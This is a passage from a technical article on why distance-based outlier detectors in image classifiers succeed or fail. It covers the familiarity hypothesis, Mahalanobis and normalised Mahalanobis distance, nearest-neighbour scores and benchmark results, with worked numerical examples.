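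In simulations with three to seven yes-or-no concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, and the similarities were lower in LLaMA-2 than in the simulations. Still, the result weakens the claim that ordinary angles are arbitrary, at least in a language model's last layer.

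### Which claims survive which changes

Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that many disputes of this kind persist because researchers don't state which changes they regard as harmless. In mathematics, a group is a set of changes that people can combine and undo, such as all the rotations of a space. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to name the group a claim assumes, and sort common measurements by the largest group that leaves each one unchanged. The table combines their classification with the proof for Mahalanobis distance.

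| Changes regarded as harmless | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | Euclidean distances | What each single neuron responds to |
| Also multiplying all neurons by one number | Angles between differences; which neighbour is nearest | Euclidean distances and fixed alarm thresholds |
| Any invertible linear change, with a shift | Whether some weighted sum can read a property; Mahalanobis distance, if recomputed | Angles; which neighbour is nearest |

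Claims about directions hold under more changes than claims about distances do. If a weighted sum of a layer's values can detect "dog", then after any invertible linear change to those values, a different weighted sum can detect it equally well. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, language models with the same output probabilities either all have a linear property of this kind or all lack it.

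Even with a perfect list of directions, we would not know how to measure distances. Joshi and colleagues proved that their method recovers concepts except for their order and scale. Someone could learn which direction stands for colour and which for texture, yet still not know how large a change in texture should count as equal to a change from pink to grey.

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers can't choose the group freely. If a network's design allows a change that never affects the output, a claim about what the network computes must still hold after that change. Their paper doesn't discuss ReLU neurons, but the rule applies to them too. Each neuron in a ReLU layer can be rescaled separately without changing the output, so the layer's Euclidean distances and cosine similarities are not properties of the function the network computes. The layer generally can't be rotated in the same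 way, because a rotated vector can contain negative numbers, which a ReLU neuron can't produce. In such a layer, a neuron's label is therefore a firmer fact about the network than the distance between two inputs.

Yao and colleagues' main example comes from the part of a transformer that computes how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. The current word has a vector called a query, q, and each earlier word has one called a key, k. The dot product q · k determines how much attention the model gives to the earlier word. In the basic design, an invertible change to all the keys, with a matching change to the queries, leaves every dot product the same. Some newer designs allow fewer such changes, but those they allow can still alter the angles between keys.

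A method called KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity with other keys. Yao and colleagues show that it could discard different words in two models that compute the same function. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, only that the angles explain why. They also construct a distance that survives the change:

d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries of [q · (k₁ − k₂)]²

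One way to measure the distance between two keys is to take the square root of the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. If the queries are (2, 0) and (2, 1), two keys that differ by 1 on the first coordinate are 2 apart, because both dot products change by 2, while two keys that differ by 1 on the second coordinate are only 0.71 apart.

This distance weights a difference by its effect on the network, whereas Mahalanobis distance weights it by its rarity in the data. The two can give very different results. In the earlier two-neuron network that computes the size of a number without its sign, 3 and −3 would be 0 apart if measured by their effect on the output, although their activation vectors are 4.24 apart. Measuring by effect makes sense for explaining the network's answers, but it could work poorly for detecting unfamiliar objects, because the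 output of a network trained without kangaroos may not depend on the differences that set a kangaroo apart.

### How training settles on a scale

Several common parts of training narrow the choice of a network's scale, so it is not random. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have a total length of 4 and its outgoing weights a length of 1. Together they add 16 + 1 = 17 to the penalty. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones reduces this to 4 + 4 = 8 without changing the output, and no other scale gives a lower total. Weight decay therefore pushes each neuron towards equal incoming and outgoing lengths, much as the separate penalties in the recommender removed the arbitrary D.

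The resulting scale is somewhat related to what the network does. If the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing lengths is 16 instead of 4, the balanced incoming length is 4 instead of 2, and the neuron's activations tend to be larger. Neurons with strong incoming and outgoing connections therefore count for more in Euclidean distances. Mahalanobis rescaling removes this weighting, which may help or hurt, depending on what the distance is meant to measure.

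Normalisation layers also restrict the choice. A common version divides each activation vector by a multiple of its length, then multiplies each neuron by a learned number called a gain. Rotating the vectors before this step doesn't change their lengths, so later weights can undo the rotation. Stretching one axis can change the lengths of different vectors by different amounts. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, but tripling the first coordinate gives them lengths of 9.8 and 12.4. The layer then divides the second vector by a larger number than the first, so no fixed set of later weights can restore both.

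Ordinary Euclidean length is thus part of the computation in such a network. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor still leaves the output unchanged, but other invertible changes generally do not. After the layer's gains are applied, single neurons can again be rescaled freely, because smaller outgoing weights cancel out a larger gain. Whether a distance is arbitrary can therefore depend on whether a researcher reads the activations before or after the normalisation layer. Steck and colleagues suggest that normalisation could help if it leads developers to train a model on cosine similarity directly, instead of computing it afterwards from a model trained on dot products.

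None of these mechanisms is designed to match human judgement. Muttenthaler's team used a single linear transformation to bring distances closer to people's odd-one-out choices. This would not have helped if training had already given every direction the weight that people give it. Some detectors likewise rescale the activations before measuring distance.

A defender of ordinary distances can answer that a trained network has one particular set of weights, and its distances are facts about that network whatever the alternatives. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say such a distance describes the weights and the training procedure together, not the function the network computes. These distances may be enough for someone who monitors a single network, if they pick out the inputs that person cares about. To say that an input is strange to image classifiers in general, a researcher would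 have to retrain the network from several random starts and check that the input is still far from the training data each time.

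## Why unfamiliar objects often land near the centre rather than far out

Whichever distance formula a detector uses, it needs a reference point to measure from. The choice of point hardly matters in Fisher's iris plot, because a setosa is far from both the other flowers and their average. In an image classifier it can matter a great deal, because pictures of unfamiliar objects often produce weak activations, which put them in the middle of the space, between the familiar classes.

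In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed an explanation called the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that a classifier's scores reveal novel objects mainly because familiar features are absent from the picture, not because new ones are present.

### From missing features to a low class score

The hypothesis is about a simple detector that flags a picture as novel if the classifier's highest class score is low. Vaze and colleagues had found that it matched more specialised methods when the classifier was well trained.

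The method works, but Dietterich (2021) said in a talk, *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, that it should not, because a classifier should discard everything about a picture that doesn't help to tell the known classes apart. He had no theory of why better classifiers also made better anomaly detectors.

The familiarity hypothesis offers an explanation, because the detector needs no information about the new object. Suppose a classifier for dogs and bicycles has four neurons, which respond to fur, muzzles, spokes and handlebars. The dog class has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and the bicycle class has the opposite weights.

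| Picture | Activations | Dog score | Bicycle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| Bicycle | (0, 0, 4, 4) | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| Kangaroo | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Dog half hidden by a fence | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Dog next to a kangaroo | (6, 5, 0, 0) | 11 | −11 | 11 |

The kangaroo scores low because it has less of what the dog neurons respond to. Its pouch and long tail have no effect, since nothing in training required the network to detect them. As the last two rows show, such a detector can't tell the kangaroo from a partly hidden dog, and it misses a kangaroo standing beside a dog.

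### Four classes and a newcomer

Weak activations also affect distances. Suppose a classifier has four equally common classes whose means lie at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10), measured from the overall mean at (0, 0). A novel input lands at (1, 1). It is √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 from the overall mean and √(9² + 1²) = 9.1 from the nearest class mean.

A typical familiar input is about 10 units from the overall mean and close to the mean of its own class. A detector that measures from the overall mean would therefore rank the novel input as the most ordinary, while one that measures from the nearest class mean would rank it as the strangest. If all training points lie within 3 units of their class means, the novel input is at least 6 units from its nearest training point.

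Mahalanobis rescaling doesn't help if the detector treats all the training data as one cloud. The four means give a variance of 50 along each axis, so the novel input is √(2/50) = 0.2 from the overall mean, while each class mean is √(100/50) = 1.4 away. The usual Mahalanobis detector for classifiers avoids this mistake by measuring the distance to each class mean, using the spread within classes, and reporting the smallest.

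Class scores agree with the nearest-class distance here. If each class has a weight vector of length 1 that points towards its mean, the highest score is 10 for a typical familiar input and 1 for the novel input.

Whether an input is an outlier in this space depends on what it is compared with. People would probably compare it with the nearest class, since nobody judges how strange an animal is by comparing it with the average of a dog, a boat, a train and a table.

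### Weaker activations in real networks

Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then showed it all ten. The network's activation vectors were much shorter for the four new classes than for the six familiar ones. Tack and colleagues found the same in a network trained without class labels.

Dietterich and Guyer looked at which activations were responsible for unfamiliar objects landing near the centre. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of familiar objects activated about 10 neurons above a threshold of 1, and pictures of unfamiliar objects activated about 6. The unfamiliar pictures activated fewer neurons at every threshold except the very lowest.

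Two-dimensional maps of the activation vectors show the familiar classes as separate clusters, with most of the novel pictures in the space between them. Dietterich and Guyer say that training pulled the familiar classes away from the centre. The maps distort distances, so the lengths and counts are better evidence. But a short vector is close to the origin, where every activation is zero. In a layer without negative activations, the origin is not the average of the training points. The four-class example treats the origin and the average as the same point for simplicity.

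Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found longer vectors for familiar inputs on both CIFAR-10 and CUB, a collection of bird species that differ only in detail. Detectors that take length into account, including the highest class score, tended to do best on the standard tests. They also remained promising in larger tests based on ImageNet, where a method that trains on examples of outliers struggled.

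### Blurring the object

The missing activations that make a vector short could be due to an unusual background rather than the object. To check, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, such as dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, such as cats, buses and sofas. The collection had only 3,794 suitable photographs, so they added about 295,000 from matching ImageNet classes.

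They then blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp, and recorded how each neuron's activation changed. They called a neuron a presence neuron for a class if blurring lowered its activation on average for that class, and an absence neuron if blurring raised it. An absence neuron can work by starting from a large constant and subtracting whatever the object contributes.

A neuron's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class, so both presence and absence neurons can raise or lower the score. If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should lower the score mainly through presence neurons with positive weights, which detect features the class normally has. Absence neurons with negative weights should also matter, since they lower the score when those features are missing.

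For each picture of a novel object, Dietterich and Guyer compared these contributions with their averages for the familiar class the network chose. The table shows how much each kind of neuron lowered the score of the picture the detector ranked most novel.

| | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Presence neurons | 6.23 | 0.13 |
| Absence neurons | 0.05 | 1.11 |

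For the most extreme picture, positive presence neurons accounted for 83% of the total, and the two kinds of neuron specified in the hypothesis accounted for 98%. Across all 857 novel pictures, positive presence neurons produced virtually all of the variation in the novelty score. They contributed more for the pictures that looked least novel than for an average familiar picture. The detector was most accurate on the pictures where their contribution had fallen the most.

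This is direct evidence about how the highest class score works, at least in this network, but it has limits as a general account of novelty. Blurring leaves the object's outline in place, so neurons that respond to outlines may have counted as background neurons. The detector was also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.671.

The experiment doesn't require anyone to know what the neurons stand for. Dietterich and Guyer define familiar features by how a neuron reacts to blurring and how the classifier weights that neuron, and they cite work showing that a single neuron can compute a complicated logical combination of simpler patterns. The "familiar features" in the hypothesis may therefore not be ones a person would recognise. If people could interpret the neurons, the same breakdown would let them explain an alarm much as a botanist explains a setosa, by saying that the picture has no muzzle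 and far less fur than a dog should have.

### Class scores against Mahalanobis distance

If the hypothesis is right and novelty shows up as a shortage of class features, the class score should detect novelty better than the distance-based Mahalanobis detector. The class score uses only the neurons that matter for the class in question. The Mahalanobis detector uses every neuron and weights each one by how much it varies, with the same weights for every class.

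Dietterich and Guyer tested this on five problems. The table gives AUROCs. The probability column uses the class scores after the network converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

| Data | Familiar and novel classes | Highest class score | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
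| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as guessing on three of the five. This is surprising after the four-class example, where distance to the nearest class mean easily distinguished the novel input. The difference is that the example had only two neurons, and both mattered.

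Suppose instead that the layer has 384 neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Two of them separate the classes, whose means are now 4 from the centre, and the novel input is still at (1, 1) on those two. The other 382 vary in the same way for familiar and novel inputs. The squared distance from a familiar input to its class mean averages 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. For the novel input it averages 392, because the two useful neurons contribute 3² + 1² = 10 instead of 2. This difference of 8 is small compared with the standard deviation, so distance gives an AUROC of only about 0.58. The class score uses only the two useful neurons and separates familiar from novel inputs almost perfectly.

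Real neurons don't divide so neatly, and the comparison covers only one version of the Mahalanobis detector, which other researchers have since improved. But it shows how a novel input can be far from every familiar class in the ways that matter and still have an ordinary total distance.

### Hidden objects and extra classes

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that hiding a familiar object would cause false alarms. When they blurred the pictures of familiar objects but kept those of novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, and the detector could barely tell the two groups apart. A person might also hesitate over a badly blurred dog, so an alarm isn't absurd, but they would know that the problem was poor visibility and not a new kind of animal.

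Researchers expected that a detector that looks for missing familiarity would also be easy to deceive. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed on one dataset and one network that small deliberate changes to a picture can easily raise its highest class score.

Their third prediction was that training on extra classes would help by giving the network more informative neurons. They took 10 familiar and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100 and trained one network on the familiar classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the scores for the 10 familiar classes. The extra training raised the AUROC of the highest class score from 0.757 to 0.886, but raised that of Mahalanobis distance only from 0.540 to 0.588.

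The extra classes made some neurons more selective. Without them, most of the 384 neurons were active on 30% to 50% of the familiar pictures, and none was active on fewer than 20%. The percentages varied much more with the extra classes, and five neurons were active on no more than 2% of the pictures. Novel pictures still activated fewer neurons than familiar ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Nobody checked whether the selective neurons were easier for people to recognise.

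The gain may be smaller when the novel objects are unlike anything in training. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in groups of five, such as five kinds of fish, so nearly every novel class probably had similar classes among the 80 extra ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with training on outliers, which did well on standard tests largely because the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers. At larger scale, they found it hard to collect outliers that covered all the inputs a network might receive.

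### Information that the scores leave out

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) tested how much a network's activations contain about what a novel object is, since the hypothesis might suggest they contain nothing. He trained a classifier on the familiar classes, then trained a second classifier to tell its activation vectors for familiar pictures from those for novel ones. He called the second classifier an oracle. It learned from vectors labelled as familiar or novel, which a detector would never have in practice. He also trained a network on all the classes, including the novel ones, to estimate how well any network of that design could do.

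| Detector | CIFAR-10 (6 familiar, 4 novel) | CIFAR-100 (80 familiar, 20 novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Isolation forest | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Oracle, same network | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

Local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own, did worse than guessing. Neither this method nor isolation forest measures distance from the overall mean, so the choice of reference point can't be the only reason distances fail.

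The oracle did considerably better than any usable detector, so the activations contain information about novel objects that the highest class score doesn't capture. In the middle of the space, cats and buses may each have their own region, which a classifier can find from labelled examples. But an oracle trained on cats and buses might not recognise a third novel class, and its AUROC is an upper limit on what a detector could achieve. Dietterich adds that simple methods such as weighted sums can't easily extract the extra information.

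The training goal also affects how well distances detect unfamiliar objects. Both distance methods did best on CIFAR-10 when Garrepalli trained the network to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes further apart. Isolation forest reached 0.679 and local outlier factor 0.660, both still below the best class-score results.

Some of the missing information may be lost in the last step, when the classifier multiplies activations by its weights. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights help to separate the known classes but suppress activations that could reveal an unknown one. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 for the chosen class adds only 0.05 to the score, even if an activation of 5 is very unusual. Their detector uses the activations from before and after this multiplication. It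 did better than earlier methods across several network designs, and did worse when either set of numbers was removed.

### Looking for what is new

A detector could also search for the new features themselves. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add a novelty score to a familiarity score:

A(x) = F(x) + w × G(x)

F is the distance from the input's activation vector to its two nearest training points, G measures how much of the input the network's computation leaves unexplained, and w sets the balance between F and G. The network is a B-cos network, in which the whole computation for one picture reduces to a single set of weights that tends to line up with the parts of the picture the network used. G is 1 minus the cosine similarity between these weights and the picture. For subtler differences, the same formula uses the activations of a later layer instead of the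 pixels.

In the kangaroo example, F would reflect the weak fur and muzzle activations, while G would rise if the pouch and tail had no counterpart in the weights. Sivaprasad and Fritz report that adding the novelty score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%, although they used the correct answers to set the alarm thresholds. Accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were the only familiar class and wolves were the novel one, but stayed at 0.83 when trucks were the familiar class and pickup trucks the novel one.

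The gain was smaller when averaged over eight benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.946 compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method, which relied on familiarity. G also doesn't identify new features directly. It measures how poorly the picture matches the network's computation, and a poor match could have other causes.

Dietterich and Guyer instead suggested training a detector for interesting content in general. If it found something in a region of the picture where the classifier's neurons were unusually inactive, the region might contain a new object. This could distinguish a kangaroo from an empty field, which a lack of familiar features alone cannot do.

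### Novel objects that land elsewhere

Some novel objects land far from the centre. In the four-class example, suppose the mean for dogs is at (10, 0) and a wolf lands at (9, 1). The wolf is 9.1 from the overall mean and 1.4 from the dog mean, while the input at (1, 1) has those distances swapped. The class-score detector would miss the wolf because its dog score is 9, and the nearest-class detector would miss it because it is close to the dog mean. A detector that measures distance from the overall mean would place it among the ordinary dogs.

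Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake novel classes for known ones they closely resemble, often with high confidence. *SphOR* (2025) tries to reduce the problem during training, partly by blending pictures and softening their labels. It also measures whether the activation vectors of familiar and novel inputs differ in direction and length.

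The familiarity hypothesis would predict this trap, since a wolf has most of the features of a dog. The trap also means that novel objects only tend to land near the centre, depending on how much they share with the familiar ones. Consistent with this, *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits was worse at detecting handwritten characters from other alphabets as novel than noisy images. Those characters share strokes with digits. But noise is also more novel than an unfamiliar letter, so the result is also compatible with a detector that responds to new features.

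The hypothesis is least certain for networks already trained on a broad range of data. Dietterich and Guyer thought that networks inevitably rely on familiarity when their training data lack the novel classes. But a network trained on millions of varied pictures may already have neurons or directions for kangaroos, even if its user uses it only to recognise dogs and bicycles.

If the four-class example had a third axis representing kangaroos, a kangaroo might land at (1, 1, 12), which is 12.1 from the overall mean and 15.0 from the nearest class mean. The kangaroo feature would make it an outlier from both. Its highest score among the four classes would still be 1, so the class-score detector would also detect it, as before, because it lacks the familiar features.

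Sivaprasad and Fritz's results are consistent with this possibility. Their network had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes before they adapted it to each test, and methods based on distance to the nearest training points did very well on several benchmarks. The best earlier method reached an AUROC of 0.991 on CIFAR-10. Unlike Dietterich and Guyer's tests, theirs used one familiar class at a time and extra training against artificial outliers, so broad training may not be the main reason for the strong results. ImageNet also includes wolves, so the network had already trained on them before the dog test, where a wolf counted as unfamiliar. An animal missing from ImageNet too would have no axis of its own and might land nearer the centre.

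## What distance-based outlier detectors can and cannot be made to do

Distances to the nearest training points worked very well in some of Sivaprasad and Fritz's tests, while Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance in three of Dietterich and Guyer's five tests. The failures might only mean that researchers had not yet found a good combination of network, distance formula and reference points, all of which engineers can change. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the failures have a more fundamental cause.

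A distance shows whether an input's activation vector is unusual, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a class the network has never seen. Li and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds: the network may never have learned the difference between these inputs and the training data, or it may have learned it along with many irrelevant differences.

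### Differences the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' activation vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and no distance formula can recover a difference that is missing from the activations.

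To estimate what larger networks miss, Li and colleagues trained an oracle much like Garrepalli's, which learns from activation vectors labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. They used four ImageNet classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar pictures: objects from classes missing from the training set (ImageNet-OOD), surface textures, and species photographs from iNaturalist. They treated the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no detector can remove. This gap shrinks only slowly as networks and their training data grow. Even the largest version of DINOv2, trained on internet-scale data, had a gap of more than 0.05 on ImageNet-OOD.

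The gap may overstate what is impossible, because the oracle uses a single weighted sum. In the earlier four-class example, the novel input at (1, 1) lies between the class means, so no weighted sum can put it on one side and all four classes on the other, but distance to the nearest class mean separates it easily. A weighted sum can separate inputs much more easily in layers with hundreds of neurons, but a more flexible oracle might still find information that this one missed.

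### Relevant directions among irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues also measured the harm from irrelevant directions. They found the directions of greatest variation across familiar and unfamiliar pictures combined, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. Choosing the best of the four numbers raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. For the two transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The activations already contained the relevant information, but irrelevant variation had obscured it, as the 382 uninformative neurons did in the earlier example.

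A working detector can't choose directions this way, because the method requires examples of the unfamiliar pictures in advance. The chosen directions also failed to transfer to other datasets. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance considerably worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist species.

An example from the same paper shows why. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Scoring each input by its distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring it by the measurement itself gives 0.92, because this doesn't flag familiar inputs with large negative values. But if the next batch of unfamiliar inputs averages −2, scoring by the measurement gives 0.08, while scoring by distance still gives 0.86. Distance is never the best score here, but it is a sensible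 choice when you don't know which side of 0 the unfamiliar inputs will be on.

This weakens the case against distances, because other methods need the same missing information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from a different source than the training data depends on how common such inputs are in both sources. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. Li and colleagues tried to supply this information by training a network on keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

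Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's class scores don't clearly favor one. Detectors that treat this uncertainty as a sign of an outlier could barely tell these ordinary photographs from the images in ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

### Measuring to the nearest training pictures

If some error is unavoidable, the practical question is how well a detector can do without seeing the unfamiliar inputs. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a simple method. It divides every activation vector by its length, so that all the vectors have length 1, and then measures the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training point:

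u = z / ‖z‖

score = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

Here u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training vector after the same division. The detector flags an input when its score passes a threshold. Using the tenth neighbour instead of the first, for instance, prevents one stray example of a kangaroo in the training data from causing the detector to miss every other kangaroo.

For vectors of length 1, ranking by Euclidean distance is the same as ranking by cosine similarity. Scaling to length 1 moves both the ordinary dog at (2, 1) and the dog that registers twice as strongly, at (4, 2), to (0.89, 0.45), so the distance between them falls from 2.24 to 0. The distance between the dog and the wheel becomes 0.63.

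The method makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar data, which can form curves, rings or separate clumps. It needs access to the training vectors, but Sun and colleagues note that modern search software can find near neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

### Why activation lengths mislead Mahalanobis distance

The usual Mahalanobis detector makes the much stronger assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the multi-dimensional version of a bell curve, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this assumption fails badly in many image networks because the activation vectors vary too much in length.

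Vectors drawn from one Gaussian in a high-dimensional space should have nearly the same length. If 1,024 independent neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, almost all the vectors have lengths between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein compared the real lengths in SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 neurons in the relevant layer, with the lengths its fitted Gaussians predict. The real lengths varied far more than predicted, both within classes and between them.

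A shared covariance matrix then fits some classes badly. Suppose one class has its mean at (20, 0, 0) and a standard deviation of 4 along the third neuron, while another has its mean at (0, 5, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 along that neuron. The shared variance there is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9. A novel input at (0, 5, 5) is five of the second class's own standard deviations from that class's mean, but only 5/2.9 = 1.7 of the shared ones, so it looks ordinary.

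Dividing by length largely fixes this. The spread along the third neuron becomes about 4/20 = 0.2 for the first class and 1/5 = 0.2 for the second, so one covariance matrix fits both. The novel input moves to (0, 0.71, 0.71) and is about 3.5 standard deviations from the second class along the third neuron alone.

In SwinV2-B, short vectors received low outlier scores whether or not the picture was familiar. This is particularly harmful if unfamiliar objects produce weak activations, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, although Müller and Hein say that unfamiliar inputs don't have shorter vectors in every network. A Mahalanobis detector may accept a single-coloured square, for example, because the square activates few neurons strongly. In three networks, the detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images. It passed all 17 in each network after Müller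 and Hein normalised the vectors.

### How much normalising helps

Mahalanobis++ is the standard Mahalanobis detector, except that it divides every activation vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar pictures. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar pictures, then measured the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. That share averaged 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 34.9% for Mahalanobis++ and 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour method.

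Normalising reduced the miss rate in all but three networks. Two of the exceptions were transformers whose vector lengths already roughly fit the Gaussian assumption, which supports the explanation that normalising helps by correcting those lengths. Even in the best network, Mahalanobis++ accepted 17.7% of the unfamiliar pictures.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add information about the other classes. A familiar picture tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the rest, while the distances from an unfamiliar picture are more even. Their score, written here so that a higher value means stranger, is

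A(x) = smallest D² − α × variance of D² across the classes

where D is the Mahalanobis++ distance to a class mean. Suppose a familiar picture has squared distances of 4, 12, 12 and 12 from four classes, and a novel one has 4, 6, 6 and 6. The nearest distances are the same, but the variances are 12 and 0.75. If α is 0.1, the scores are 2.8 and 3.9, so the novel picture now ranks as stranger.

The table shows Kim and Yoon's average AUROCs over several collections of unfamiliar pictures. The ImageNet column also averages over three networks.

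| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 0.900 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |

Normalising accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and the variance term adds about 0.01 or less. Kim and Yoon chose α using validation examples of unfamiliar pictures, so part of that 0.01 may depend on having such examples.

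### What normalising gives up

Mahalanobis distance provably stays the same under any invertible linear change, but the proof no longer applies once the detector divides by length. Rotating the axes still doesn't change the distance, but recomputing the covariance can't generally correct for rescaling a single neuron.

Suppose a network's activations for pictures of one class point along (1, 0), those for another class point along (0, 1), and a new input is at (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from both. If an engineer triples the first neuron's activation and divides its outgoing weights by 3, the network's answers stay the same, but the input moves to (3, 1), which is 18 degrees from the first class and 72 degrees from the second. Mahalanobis++ could therefore flag the input as an outlier in one network but not in another that gives identical answers.

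So the more accurate detector depends more on details that don't affect the network's output. But using the invariant distance instead would have made detection less accurate in 41 of Müller and Hein's 44 networks.

### Why Mahalanobis distance works in some studies and fails in others

Part of the answer is the range of pictures the network trained on. Several of Müller and Hein's networks come in two versions, one trained only on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and one trained first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The table gives the miss rates for three of these pairs.

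| Network | Training | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 1,000 classes only | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Larger collection first | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 1,000 classes only | 47.9% | 40.1% |
| SwinV2-B | Larger collection first | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 classes only | 49.6% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Larger collection first | 25.7% | 28.3% |

For ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, broader training reduced the miss rate by more than normalising did. Broader training may have taught the networks more of the differences that an unfamiliar object might show. Some of the "unfamiliar" objects may also have appeared in the larger collection, so the network would already have seen them even though they weren't among the classifier's labels. Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR networks were trained on only 6 or 10 classes, so they had much less chance to learn such differences.

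A detector will also look much worse if the unfamiliar pictures used to test it come mostly from classes closely related to the training classes. Kim and Yoon found that, on the same three ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis++ had an average AUROC of 0.957 for iNaturalist pictures but only 0.715 for SSB-Hard, a collection designed to resemble ImageNet more closely.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied these influences together in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 22 detectors on a convolutional network that they trained from scratch and a pretrained transformer that they adapted, using four sets of familiar pictures. They grouped the unfamiliar pictures by their distance from the familiar ones in CLIP's feature space.

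In the convolutional network, class scores worked best for detecting the unfamiliar pictures closest to the training data, while detectors based on angles and boundaries between classes did better on more distant ones. In the transformer, the best detectors often measured how much of an activation vector lay outside the main directions of the training data. Mahalanobis++ beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformer. It was rarely among the best detectors on these small pictures, but on ImageNet it ranked first more often than any other detector.

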